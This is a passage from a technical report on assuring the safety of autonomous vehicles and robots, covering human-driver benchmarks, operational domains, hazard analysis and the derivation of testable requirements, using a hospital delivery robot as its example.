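One way to supply objective metrics is to define the careful and competent driver numerically. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, does this for situations such as another car cutting in ahead. The model driver perceives a risk once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g, about 7.6 metres per second squared. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

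Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing a steady 40 km/h cuts in. The gap between them shrinks by about 5.6 metres every second.

| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the risk and moving to the brake | 1.15 s | 6.4 m |
| Braking builds to full strength | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

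The model driver therefore avoids the crash if the gap is more than 10 metres when the risk becomes perceptible. If the gap is 9 metres, the crash counts as one that a careful and competent driver could not have prevented, so the system is not required to avoid it.

This gives every manufacturer the same answer, and a computer can run it over thousands of simulated cut-ins. But the answer depends on the driver model. A later amendment added an alternative model of a driver who anticipates trouble and slows down earlier, so even this one regulation contains two models of a careful and competent driver.

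Waymo built a more elaborate reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its reaction time depends on how quickly the scene stops matching what a driver would expect, so it reacts sooner to a car that brakes hard straight ahead than to one that drifts slowly across a lane marking. In 2022 Waymo's researchers simulated real fatal crashes in Arizona, putting NIEON and the company's own software in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. The British government says that such an "ideal human driver" may resemble a careful and competent one, under some definitions. NIEON is probably a stricter standard than "careful and competent" requires, because no real person watches the right part of the road all the time.

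Both models deal with the few seconds after a conflict has begun, but much of what makes a driver careful happens earlier. A careful driver passing a row of parked vans near a school slows down before any child appears. A reference driver who passed the vans at full speed would be careless, even with reactions good enough to pass a braking test.

### A driving test

The other approach starts from what careful drivers do. Britain's driving test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the driving examiners' framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes, and the government expects it to support full authorisation later. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar assessment for lane-keeping systems. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme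 for driving examiners, a much higher standard than an ordinary licence requires.

An examiner can notice the car going too fast past the vans. People also seem to think about driving this way, since participants in the government's workshops described good driving in terms of behaviour far more readily than in statistics. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

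It is difficult to infer low risk on the road from good behaviour on a test. The government considers that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. For people, test performance is only a rough guide to risk, since newly qualified drivers have all passed the test but crash more often than experienced ones. For machines, it is less reliable still. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and it works partly because the examiner can assume that candidates have many basic abilities, such as recognising a horse or a person lying in the road. A machine might drive very well for 40 minutes without being able to recognise either.

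The two approaches have different weaknesses, so a sensible regulator would ask for both. The regulator can use the examiner's list to establish what the vehicle should do in ordinary traffic, then use the reference driver to test how it handles emergencies that no examiner could safely stage. Neither approach can be used to estimate how often the vehicle will make a rare mistake, so the regulator also needs crash records.

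### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo has the most extensive record. Its peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. Over that distance, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. By September 2025, Waymo's updated figures covered 127 million miles and showed about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

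The baseline is the crash rate of human drivers on surface streets in the cities where Waymo operates, drawn largely from police reports. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents the average driver, not the careful and competent one. Serious crashes are also rare enough that a few more would have noticeably changed the headline figure. A separate study used insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims, although it too used data that Waymo provided.

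Even so, Waymo's cars probably meet the stricter standard for injuries on the streets where they have been driving. In the invented example at the start of this section, 85% fewer crashes would mean 15 where the average driver has 100. Careful drivers would do better than that only if the careless tenth of driving caused more than 86% of all crashes, which seems unlikely. For deaths, even 127 million miles is still too few to tell whether the cars meet the standard.

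Applying the result to other companies or countries would be a mistake. Under the last of the British principles, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". Waymo's published baseline is American and includes many drivers who did not meet that description, so the company would need a new comparison for London. The source of that data is not obvious, because police records cover drivers who crash and contain little about the miles that sober, attentive people drive without incident.

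### Errors no human would make

A robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software was tracking only the front half. A careful and competent driver would almost never do this, yet the crash is hard to judge against any human benchmark. Under a statistical standard, it is one crash in a total that may still be much lower than the human one, whereas under a behavioural standard, the car failed to respond to a large and obvious hazard, regardless of its record elsewhere.

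The statistical reading has some merit. Machines don't fall asleep at the wheel as people do, and it would be odd to forgive that familiar error while condemning an unfamiliar one that does the same harm. The government accepts that automated vehicles will differ from human drivers in ways that may bring new risks, and that expecting no collisions would be unrealistic.

But a strange error is worse in two practical respects. When one driver dozes off, we learn little about the next driver, whereas every car with the same software will probably make the same mistake with the next articulated bus. Other people also can't protect themselves from a mistake they have no reason to expect. The UN's other requirement, the absence of unreasonable risk, lets an authority treat the flaw as a defect to be fixed, as American regulators do, however safe the fleet is on average.

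### Machines that could do better

The opposite problem arises when matching a person is too easy. In the cut-in example, an automated car with the same brakes that began braking after 0.3 seconds would need a gap of only a little over 5 metres. With a gap of 7 metres, it could avoid a crash that the model driver could not. If its makers tuned it to react no faster than a person, it could hit the other car and still meet the benchmark, and someone may be hurt in a crash that was avoidable.

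One remedy is to raise the standard, but the British objection that nobody can define a driver better than careful and competent has some force. A regulator could avoid having to define one by applying the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Under that test, a company would have to make braking faster if this needed only a software change, unless it caused other problems, such as more rear-end collisions. The human benchmark could then serve as the minimum, as the draft describes it, and how much further a company has to go would depend on what is practicable.

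Machines will also be worse than people at some things for a long time, and the standard should allow for that. A driver can catch a pedestrian's eye at a crossing and wave them across. A car that can't do this might be just as safe if it gives way earlier and waits longer. It makes sense to call the human driver a "technology-neutral comparator" because the vehicle has to be as safe as the driver but can use different methods.

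### A comparator for the hospital robot

The hospital's delivery robots have so far replaced only porters in this example, but a real fleet would rarely replace just one job. The same robots might carry blood samples that nurses used to take to the laboratory, and make night deliveries that nobody made before. Hospital delivery work also has no equivalent of the driving licence, the Highway Code or the UN regulation that models a careful and competent driver.

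The hospital could base the standard on an imaginary attentive porter who takes about a second to react and walks at 1.4 metres a second. This porter would cover 1.4 metres before starting to pull the trolley back. The robot should stop in no more space than the porter would need with the same load. This check is easy to carry out and useful for blind corners. It is less useful in a crowded corridor, where a porter avoids most collisions by saying "excuse me" or by hanging back when a patient looks unsteady.

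A list of behaviours would transfer better. Experienced porters, nurses and physiotherapists could agree that a considerate robot on a ward should give way to beds, leave room for a drip stand, never wait in front of a fire door, and slow down near anyone on crutches. They could then follow the robot for a few weeks and score it against the list. The list would also apply to the night deliveries, which no human ever made.

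Neither method would show whether the hospital as a whole had become safer. To find out, the managers could apply the second British aim and compare corridor injuries before and after the robots arrive, whatever their cause. This comparison doesn't require a human counterpart to the robots, but it needs decent records from beforehand, with injuries to staff and patients counted separately.

Some of what the robots do has no human equivalent. Six of them may queue for the same lift, or all stop at once when the wireless network fails. Asking what a careful and competent porter would do doesn't help the hospital decide what the robots should do in these cases, so it has to go back to asking who could be hurt, how badly, and what it would cost to prevent it.

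## Operating conditions and the hazards that arise in them

To find out who could be hurt, the hospital first has to describe where its robots will work and what else happens there, because the same behaviour can protect people in one place and injure them in another. McDermid and colleagues place a humanoid robot in both a factory and a retirement home. Suppose it opens its hands whenever its sensors register an unexpected pull. Whether that is safe depends on where the robot is and what it is holding. In the factory, it frees a worker whose sleeve has caught on a crate, and at worst the crate lands on a steel-capped boot. In the home, the robot may be helping a resident out of a chair when the resident's knees give way. The sensors register this as an unexpected pull too, so the robot lets go and the resident falls. Holding on would be right in the home, but in the factory it could drag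 the worker along with the crate.

Older driverless systems mostly avoided this problem by controlling their surroundings. On the Docklands Light Railway in London, physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the trains. A hospital can't fence patients out of its corridors, so the description of an autonomous system's operating conditions there has to include them.

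### Describing the context

The description has four parts, and each one reduces what the robot's supplier has to specify.

| Part | Example for the hospital robot | What the supplier can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The robot drives itself; staff load and unload it | Handling trays and medicines |
| Environment | Indoor corridors with level, well-lit floors | Kerbs, rain, darkness |
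| Scenarios | Deliveries between the stores and the wards | Guiding visitors, moving patients |
| Assumptions | Cleaners close off a wet floor until it dries | Braking on standing water |

The system boundary separates the machine from everything it has to work with. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot that relies on a person to load its packages safely. Drawing the boundary takes some thought because it affects what the supplier must do. If the hospital robot's supplier also controls the lifts, it must specify what the doors do when a robot is halfway in. If the hospital controls them, the supplier must build a robot that copes with whatever the doors do.

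The description of the environment needs the right amount of detail. Listing "door" is too coarse, because a laser scanner may not detect a glass door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, Hawkins and colleagues list children separately from adults. But ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and four values each give more than a million, far too many to analyse one by one.

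A scenario adds time to a scene, or snapshot, such as a robot in a corridor with staff nearby. A robot and a nurse approaching the same corner from opposite sides is a scenario, because the analyst can ask what happens next.

Assumptions are what the supplier takes for granted about the rest. The wet-floor assumption in the table is risky, because sooner or later a robot will meet a puddle that no cleaner knew about. The hospital can only check an assumption if someone has written it down. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, mostly at carmakers and their suppliers. All of them thought a clear description of the context was important for safety, but they said that developers don't always make clear which parts of it are assumptions.

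### The road term and the broader one

A road vehicle's surroundings are usually described by its operational design domain, or ODD. The engineering body SAE defines this as the conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", such as particular places, weather or times of day. According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's draft global regulation required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

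SACE, the York guidance, uses the term operational domain model, or ODM. McDermid and colleagues chose a different name because the idea applies to more than vehicles. The hospital robot's model must include drip stands and fire doors rather than lane markings, and the model for an autonomous insulin pump must include nurses, doctors and other medical devices.

The ODM is also defined more strictly than the ODD. The ODD covers the conditions a system is designed for, while the ODM covers those in which developers can demonstrate acceptable safety. On a literal reading, a car designed for heavy rain but tested only in drizzle has heavy rain in its ODD but not yet in its ODM. Hawkins and colleagues treat the terms as equivalent for cars, and a careful manufacturer would make them match, but a buyer should still ask for evidence that the car is acceptably safe throughout its ODD.

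Evidence from testing in one place may not transfer to another. According to HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), a regulator could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then approve it for a route in Milton Keynes. Roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be feasible in the foreseeable future.

Most of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed also wanted a description of conditions outside the ODD in which a system performs worse but is still safe. SACE has a related idea, the reduced operating domain, which narrows the permitted conditions when, for example, a component fails. A shuttle that loses its long-range sensors can still take its passengers to a safe place if it drives slowly enough to rely on the short-range ones.

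### Finding hazardous scenarios

SACE's next stage is to look for hazards in this context. The analyst first lists the machine's interactions, including those unrelated to its job. For the hospital robot, the list includes a ward clerk signing for medicines, which is part of its job, and a toddler wanting to ride on the cabinet, which is not. The analyst then breaks each scenario into steps and marks where the machine has to establish a fact and where it has to make a decision.

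For each decision, the analyst compares the true state of the world with the machine's world model and works out the result of each option. Hawkins and colleagues do this for an office robot with an object in its path. Carrying on causes a collision and slowing down causes a gentler one, whether or not the robot has detected the object. Stopping is also a "possible obstruction hazard".

Suppose the hospital robot is in a corridor and a team may be coming up behind it with a bed. It can carry on, stop where it is, or pull into the nearest recess.

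| Team really coming? | Team in the world model? | Carry on | Stop | Pull into recess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Delays the team | Blocks the team | Safe if the recess is empty |
| Yes | No | Delays the team, or the bed hits the robot | Blocks the team | No reason to do this |
| No | Yes | Safe | Someone behind may walk into it | May cut across someone overtaking |
| No | No | Safe | Someone behind may walk into it | No reason to do this |

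The top row shows that the robot can detect the bed perfectly and still choose badly. A false alarm can also be dangerous, because a robot making way for a bed that isn't there may knock over somebody walking past. Hawkins and colleagues find a similar hazard in a driverless car that stops at a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist, because the car behind may hit it.

When the lift doors open, the robot must either enter or wait. If a patient on crutches is coming out and the scanner has missed them, entering causes a collision. The planner might also send the robot in after a correct detection because it predicts that the patient will step aside. Waiting is better, but a robot that waits right in front of the doors traps the patient inside.

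If the lift is empty but the robot's world model contains a passenger, the robot waits, the doors close and it has to call the lift again. A single error delays the robot by a minute, but if a mirror on the back wall causes the error every time, a ward could be left without an urgent antibiotic. Inaction can also do harm in Hawkins and colleagues' insulin pump example, where the pump correctly detects rising blood sugar but does not change the infusion rate.

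The analyst can also grade the severity of each outcome. The same impact might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor can make an impact harder.

Each hazardous scenario on the final list combines a situation, a state of the environment and a decision. For example, the robot is waiting for a lift, a person is coming out, and the robot enters. The scenario leaves out the robot's world model because a missed detection and a bad prediction are different causes of the same scenario. The supplier has to deal with both causes.

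Somebody independent should then check the list, and simulation can help find combinations the analysts overlooked. For the hospital, the reviewers should probably include a night nurse, who will know that confused patients sometimes follow a moving trolley through an open door.

### What HAZOP and STPA add

The bed table allows for only one kind of error in the world model, where it wrongly shows the team as present or absent. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can find subtler errors. Engineers take an element of the design and use a list of guidewords to think of ways it could deviate from what they intended. Hawkins and colleagues suggest guidewords for perception, which could apply to the bed team as follows.

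| Guideword | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Less | The robot detects one nurse when there are two |
| Part of | It detects the front of the bed but not the back |
| Other than | It classifies the bed as a parked trolley |
| Intermittent | It loses the bed whenever a nurse walks in front |
| Erroneous but credible | It detects the bed but calculates the wrong speed |

"Part of" would also have prompted engineers to consider the robotaxi error with the articulated bus. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, has published guidance on using such methods for autonomous systems. SCSC (2022) suggests focusing on outcomes for the whole machine, such as a vehicle stopping too late, rather than component actions such as late braking.

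A HAZOP may miss accidents in which every component works as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to avoid and treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, including the people, and then asks when it would be dangerous to give each command, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, continue it for too long, or stop it too soon.

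Suppose a remote dispatcher can tell a stalled robot to move on, but the video feed runs ten seconds behind. The dispatcher sees an empty corridor and presses "resume" just after a patient has bent down in front of the robot, below the scanner's beam. The robot hits the patient, even though the dispatcher followed the procedure, the delay was within its specified limit and the robot obeyed a valid command. An analyst who asked when "resume" would be dangerous would have a good chance of finding this problem in advance.

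### Hazards that involve other people

A robot can cause an injury without touching anyone. If it stops in a busy corridor, a patient may step around it into the path of a bed. Hawkins and colleagues address a similar concern with a requirement that the alarms on an intensive care insulin pump must not unnecessarily distract nurses from other tasks.

Handing control to a person can also create hazards. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car. At 100 km/h, the car travels almost a kilometre in that time. People are also bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene. They lose skills they seldom practise, and a handover is most likely in difficult conditions, when they most need those skills.

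An operator who doesn't understand what a machine is doing may override it when it is behaving safely. But always letting the machine overrule the operator would also be dangerous. SCSC cites an aircraft whose software blocked the thrust reversers when it was already on the ground. The aircraft ran off the runway, and people died. At a minimum, everyone needs to know who is in control at any moment.

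Attackers can create hazards deliberately. The University of York defines an attack scenario as a sequence of events through which someone may exploit a vulnerability. Someone with access to the hospital's network might send a false alarm that makes every robot stop, including those in doorways. A visitor can carry out a cruder attack without equipment, by standing in front of a robot to hold it in place. Accident statistics are a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack, because an attacker could make all the robots fail during an evacuation even if that might happen by chance only once in a century.

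### The edge of the context

McDermid and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems will always stay inside their intended domain. Conditions can change suddenly, or the domain's boundary may be vague. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that can operate in rain but not in snow, and must decide whether sleet counts as rain or snow.

A machine often has to recognise the boundary indirectly. In another of their examples, a car has a limit on how heavy the rain may be, but its only rain sensor is the one that controls the windscreen wipers. The developers treat the switch to fast wiping as the limit, which is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the actual limit. Similarly, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simpler limit of 12 km/h.

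Suppose the hospital robot is safe with up to ten people within five metres. Its scanner may miss people standing behind others, so the supplier could set the limit at eight. If the robot resumed autonomous operation as soon as the count fell back to eight, it might switch in and out throughout visiting time, so it could wait until the count reached five. Unnecessary handovers and stops are also risky, so Hawkins and colleagues check whether a machine recognises too early or too late that it is leaving or re-entering its domain.

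In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall of Waymo vehicles after several incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. If the sites were outside the cars' ODD, the cars failed to recognise its boundary; if inside, they mishandled a situation they should have been able to deal with. Construction sites can appear overnight, so an ODD boundary that excludes them is difficult to map in advance.

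According to Hawkins and colleagues, a machine should never start operating autonomously while outside its domain. In the hospital, a robot could do this if a porter switched it to manual, pushed it out to the loading bay, and left it there until a timer switched it back to autonomous operation.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Developers need a minimum-risk strategy for a machine that leaves its domain. Sometimes the machine can go back. A submersible that has sunk too deep, for example, can rise. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands. The strategy is harder to choose for a drone blown out to sea, because landing immediately would put it in the water.

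SCSC points out that stopping, the obvious strategy for a ground vehicle, may leave a car in danger in a motorway lane or on a level crossing. Developers therefore have to define a safe state and make sure the vehicle can reach it. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, and another that caught fire after driving over a lit firework. A car can't move somewhere safer once its battery is flat, so it has to set off while it still has enough charge to get there.

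Flooding presents a similar problem. Hawkins and colleagues give a flash flood as an example of conditions that take a vehicle outside its domain without warning. In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when San Francisco's streets flooded (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). Stopping before deep water is sensible, but a row of stopped cars may block the road for people trying to leave. Pulling over can also be dangerous, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while doing so in 2023.

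Regulators are still working out what to require. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's new standard requires a vehicle to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre if the person meant to take over doesn't respond, and to be capable of changing lanes to do so. The UN drafts came to call the state a vehicle should reach a "mitigated risk condition". In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached this condition in an unsafe stopping place, a term the draft left undefined. A car that stopped on a level crossing might therefore not appear in the reports as a failure.

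A reasonable strategy for the hospital robot would be to move slowly to the nearest marked bay, stop there and call a porter. It should get clear of doorways and lifts first, and reserve enough charge for the trip. If it can't move, it should call for help at once, and the hospital needs someone who can push it out of the way.

### Whether the list can be complete

At this stage, a safety case that follows SACE's argument pattern has to support the claim that developers have identified "all hazardous scenarios". Yet Hawkins and colleagues accept that a setting like an urban street has too many scenarios for anyone to specify exhaustively, so developers can't support the claim if "all" is literal.

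Experience on the roads supports the objection. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. The difficulty is also inherent in the machines' purpose. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, says that the ability to respond to the unexpected makes autonomous systems valuable but also makes it hard to have confidence in them.

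A safety case needs justified confidence, which is possible without a complete list of scenarios. Developers can support that confidence by showing that people with different experience reviewed those identified, that simulations explored combinations of them, and that records from real operation contain few surprises.

The hospital could also estimate how often its robots will meet something new. Suppose the robots have logged 1,000 encounters in the corridors, staff have sorted these into kinds, and 20 kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind at about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. With 200 encounters a day, the hospital should expect about four of them to be new. If the robots had logged 10,000 encounters and only one kind had occurred just once, it should expect something new about every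 50 days. The estimate depends on how finely staff sort the encounters and assumes that the corridors stay much the same. It does not measure how dangerous the next new encounter will be.

A good general rule can cover cases that nobody listed. If a robot always travels slowly enough to stop within the clear floor it can detect, it will stop for a therapy dog or a dropped cake, provided the scanner detects it. The rule doesn't help with the bed team, because stopping is the hazard in that case. Analysts should therefore spend most of their effort on situations where the usual safe response could make things worse.

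Some gaps will remain, so the robot must also be able to respond safely to unexpected situations, and the hospital must keep looking for new hazards. SCSC recommends monitoring for use outside the intended domain, both to trigger an immediate safe response and to find recurring problems. If the robots exceed their crowd limit every visiting hour, the hospital should change their routes or timetable, or ask the supplier for a robot that can handle the crowd.

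## From a hazard to a requirement that can be tested

In one hazardous scenario on the hospital's list, the robot is travelling along a corridor and carries on as a person walks towards it. An engineer can't test a robot against this description because it leaves out what the robot should do instead. The supplier has to turn it into a requirement on the whole robot, and then into requirements on the robot's parts, including software that has learned from examples to recognise people.

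### Requirements on the whole machine

The safe operating concept comes first. In SACE, it contains the definition of "sufficiently safe", the requirements on the system as a whole, and any reduced operating domains. Hawkins and colleagues want these requirements to describe only behaviour observable from outside the machine. For the corridor, the supplier might write: "When a person walks towards the moving robot, the robot shall stop before they meet."

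The sentence doesn't include brakes or cameras. A supplier that began with "the brakes shall stop the robot within half a metre" would have set a stopping distance before working out how far the robot can see, and might never consider making the robot drive more slowly.

The wording follows templates that SACE recommends. "While" introduces a state, "when" a triggering event, "if" an unwanted event such as a failure, and "where" an optional feature. A requirement that always applies, such as that an excavator must never exceed its maximum tilting angle, needs none of these words. Templates help with muddled grammar but not with vague words, so the project also needs a dictionary that defines its terms. Its definition of "a person walks" would have to cover someone in a wheelchair.

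Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety argument templates for the defence laboratory Dstl, say that requirements can stand in for the property people want only if they are well-defined, complete and valid. "The robot shall yield to pedestrians" is not well-defined. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a requirement that can't be tested until someone restates it as a distance. "The robot shall stop whenever anyone is within four metres" is easy to test but not valid, since the robot would stop for people walking away from it and block the team with the bed. The corridor requirement is better, but the set is incomplete without another requirement that covers the bed.

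Yang and colleagues suggest tracking what fraction of requirements have a runnable test. This would catch requirements that are too vague to test, such as SACE's rule against insulin pump alarms that "unnecessarily" distract nurses, which nobody can test until people agree which alarms are necessary. But a supplier could score 100% with requirements as bad as the four-metre rule, so people who know the wards still have to check that the requirements are the right ones.

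### How much space the robot needs

To test the corridor requirement, an engineer needs to know how far apart the robot and the person must be when the robot starts to respond. The values here are illustrative. The person walks at 1.6 metres a second and the robot moves at 1.0. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then slows by 1.0 metre per second every second, so it stops 1.3 seconds after detecting the person.

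| What uses up the gap | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 1.3 | 2.08 m |
| The robot travels while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.30 m |
| The robot brakes | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 1.0) | 0.50 m |
| Margin | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 3.08 m |

The person covers two-thirds of that distance. Better brakes would help mainly by giving the person less time to walk.

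The total assumes the robot detects the person immediately. Suppose its camera takes ten frames a second and the supplier allows three frames for detection. In those 0.3 seconds the gap closes by another 0.78 metres, so the required separation rises to 3.86 metres. Halving the robot's speed to 0.5 metres a second reduces the required separation to about 2.39 metres, or 1.76 without the detection allowance.

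The supplier can also run the calculation backwards, to find the highest safe speed for a given gap. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the formula for robot arms:

v = √(h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − h

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *h* the person's speed, *a* the braking rate, *T* the reaction time, *d* the gap and *C* the margin. With the detection allowance, *T* is 0.6 seconds. At a blind corner where the robot can see only 2 metres of floor, it may travel at up to 0.35 metres a second. If someone walking towards the robot is within 1.16 metres, the robot must already be standing still.

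These answers depend on the assumption that people walk. Hospital staff sometimes run, and at 3 metres a second a runner would need a gap of 6.1 metres. The supplier could design for runners and accept a slower robot, or record that the design doesn't allow for them, so that the hospital can decide whether to keep the robots off the route to the resuscitation room.

### The rule for industrial robots

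Factories already use this calculation, where it is called speed and separation monitoring. The full rule has six terms. Three are the distances in the table, and the others allow for a body part reaching past the point of detection, for error in the person's measured position, and for error in the robot's own. The hospital robot's margin of 0.2 metres has to cover all three allowances, which is tight. Yang and colleagues use 0.33 metres in their example. They find that every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the separation, so a robot with a slower AI model needs more room.

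The rule used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed that specification and put the separation formula in a normative annex, so it is now a binding part of the standard. The walking speed of 1.6 metres a second also comes from a standard. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), ISO 13855 sets it for positioning safety devices such as light curtains. The same paper warns that when the robot can walk towards the person, the two speeds add up.

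The hospital can borrow the method, but the standard doesn't apply to its robot. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 excludes the movement of mobile platforms and any use where the public has access. Factory workers know where the robot is and have usually had some training, whereas hospital visitors have had none.

Strict separation can also make a robot nearly useless. Parma and colleagues simulated a robot arm near a moving person for a little over four hours. Under the conventional rule, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its task. With a controller that used the person's measured acceleration and could steer the arm off its path, it finished 994 laps. But leaving the path can cause collisions with fixed objects or confuse people nearby, so the researchers built a second controller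 to limit the detours. It reduced the average path error by 63%. A hospital robot that swerves around visitors would need similar limits.

People in a corridor will sometimes pass within arm's length of the robot. When a robot can't keep its distance, the industrial standard lets designers limit the force of contact instead. Hartmann and colleagues report that the standard lists limits for 29 regions of the body, taken from tables of pain thresholds. In the simple model that Yang and colleagues use, peak force is proportional to the robot's speed. The hospital should probably set lower limits than a factory would, because a push that only annoys a factory worker could knock over a patient on crutches.

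### Dividing the requirement among the parts

The supplier must now divide the 3.86 metres among the people who build the robot's parts. SACE calls each level of detail a tier. The whole machine is tier 0, and lower tiers cover its subsystems and then their components. An example division follows the cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

| Step | Requirement | Share of the calculation |
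|---|---|---|
| Sense | Supply a usable image of the floor ahead, to at least 4 m, every 0.1 s | Sets the length of a frame |
| Understand | Detect an approaching person within three frames; process each image in 0.1 s; locate the person to within 0.1 m | 0.3 s for detection, 0.1 s of reaction, half the margin |
| Decide | Order a stop within 0.1 s if the gap is too small for the current speed | 0.1 s of reaction |
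| Act | Start braking within 0.1 s of the order; slow by at least 1.0 m/s² with a full load | 0.1 s of reaction, braking distance |

The division has to be traceable, so that anyone can follow a number in the table back to the corridor requirement and the hazard behind it. Suppose the supplier buys a brake controller and finds that it takes 0.2 seconds to respond instead of 0.1. Traceability lets an engineer see that the robot now needs 4.12 metres, when the delay would otherwise look like a small shortfall in a bought-in part. The engineer can then slow the robot down, save a tenth of a second elsewhere or buy a different controller. Hawkins and colleagues expect this kind of revision, and expect work on the parts to reveal requirements missing from a higher tier.

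But a link in a database isn't enough, because some of what people meant by the original requirement always stays unwritten and is easily lost as work passes between teams. The team that builds the detector may receive only the line "detect an approaching person within three frames". If nobody tells them that the purpose is to protect patients, they may not think of someone crawling to the nurses' station after a fall. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for an explanation at each tier of why meeting the new requirements would satisfy the old ones. They think this is often harder for autonomous systems than for traditional ones, because the semantic gaps can be large.

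### How often the detector may miss someone

No detector is perfect, so the requirement can't be to detect a person within three frames every time. Suppose the supplier decides that the detector may miss a person in all three frames at most once in a million approaches. With 200 approaches a day, that is about once in 14 years.

How good the detector must be on a single frame depends on whether its misses are independent. If they are, and the chance of a miss in each frame is *p*, the chance of three in a row is *p*³, so *p* can be as high as 1%. But one cause, such as a dark coat against a dark door, may spoil all three frames. If misses always occur together, the chance of missing all three is *p*, so *p* can't exceed 0.0001%, a limit ten thousand times stricter.

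Real detectors fall in between, but even partial dependence greatly reduces the miss rate that can be allowed. If each miss makes the next one 50% likely, the chance of three in a row is *p* × 0.5 × 0.5, and *p* can be no more than 0.0004%. A requirement to detect people in 99% of frames would be nearly useless on its own, because a detector could meet it while missing one person in every hundred in every frame. The supplier should instead write the requirement for the run of three frames.

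Longer runs of misses should have a separate, stricter limit. If the detector finds the person on the fourth frame, and measurement error hasn't used up the margin, the robot will be moving at about 4 centimetres a second when it reaches them. If the detector takes ten frames, the robot will still be moving at 80 centimetres a second.

The requirement is precise, but testing it directly would take far too long. Yang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test with no failures in *n* independent trials shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. The hospital would need three million approaches without a failure, which would take 41 years. Tests in the same place on the same afternoon also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. In an example from the same paper, 300 runs in 15 sessions provide only about as much evidence as 103 independent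 runs, assuming a modest correlation within each session.

A second sensor makes the problem more manageable. If the camera misses one person in a thousand, and a laser scanner misses one in a thousand of the people the camera misses, the combination meets the target. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support each figure, although the scanner's trials must use people the camera has missed. A second camera of the same model would be much less useful, because both would probably miss the person in the dark coat.

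### Why "detect pedestrians" is hard to specify

For components that use machine learning, SACE is used with a companion method, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, and developers who follow it translate the requirements on a component into requirements on the model and its training data. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) applies AMLAS to an object detector for driving.

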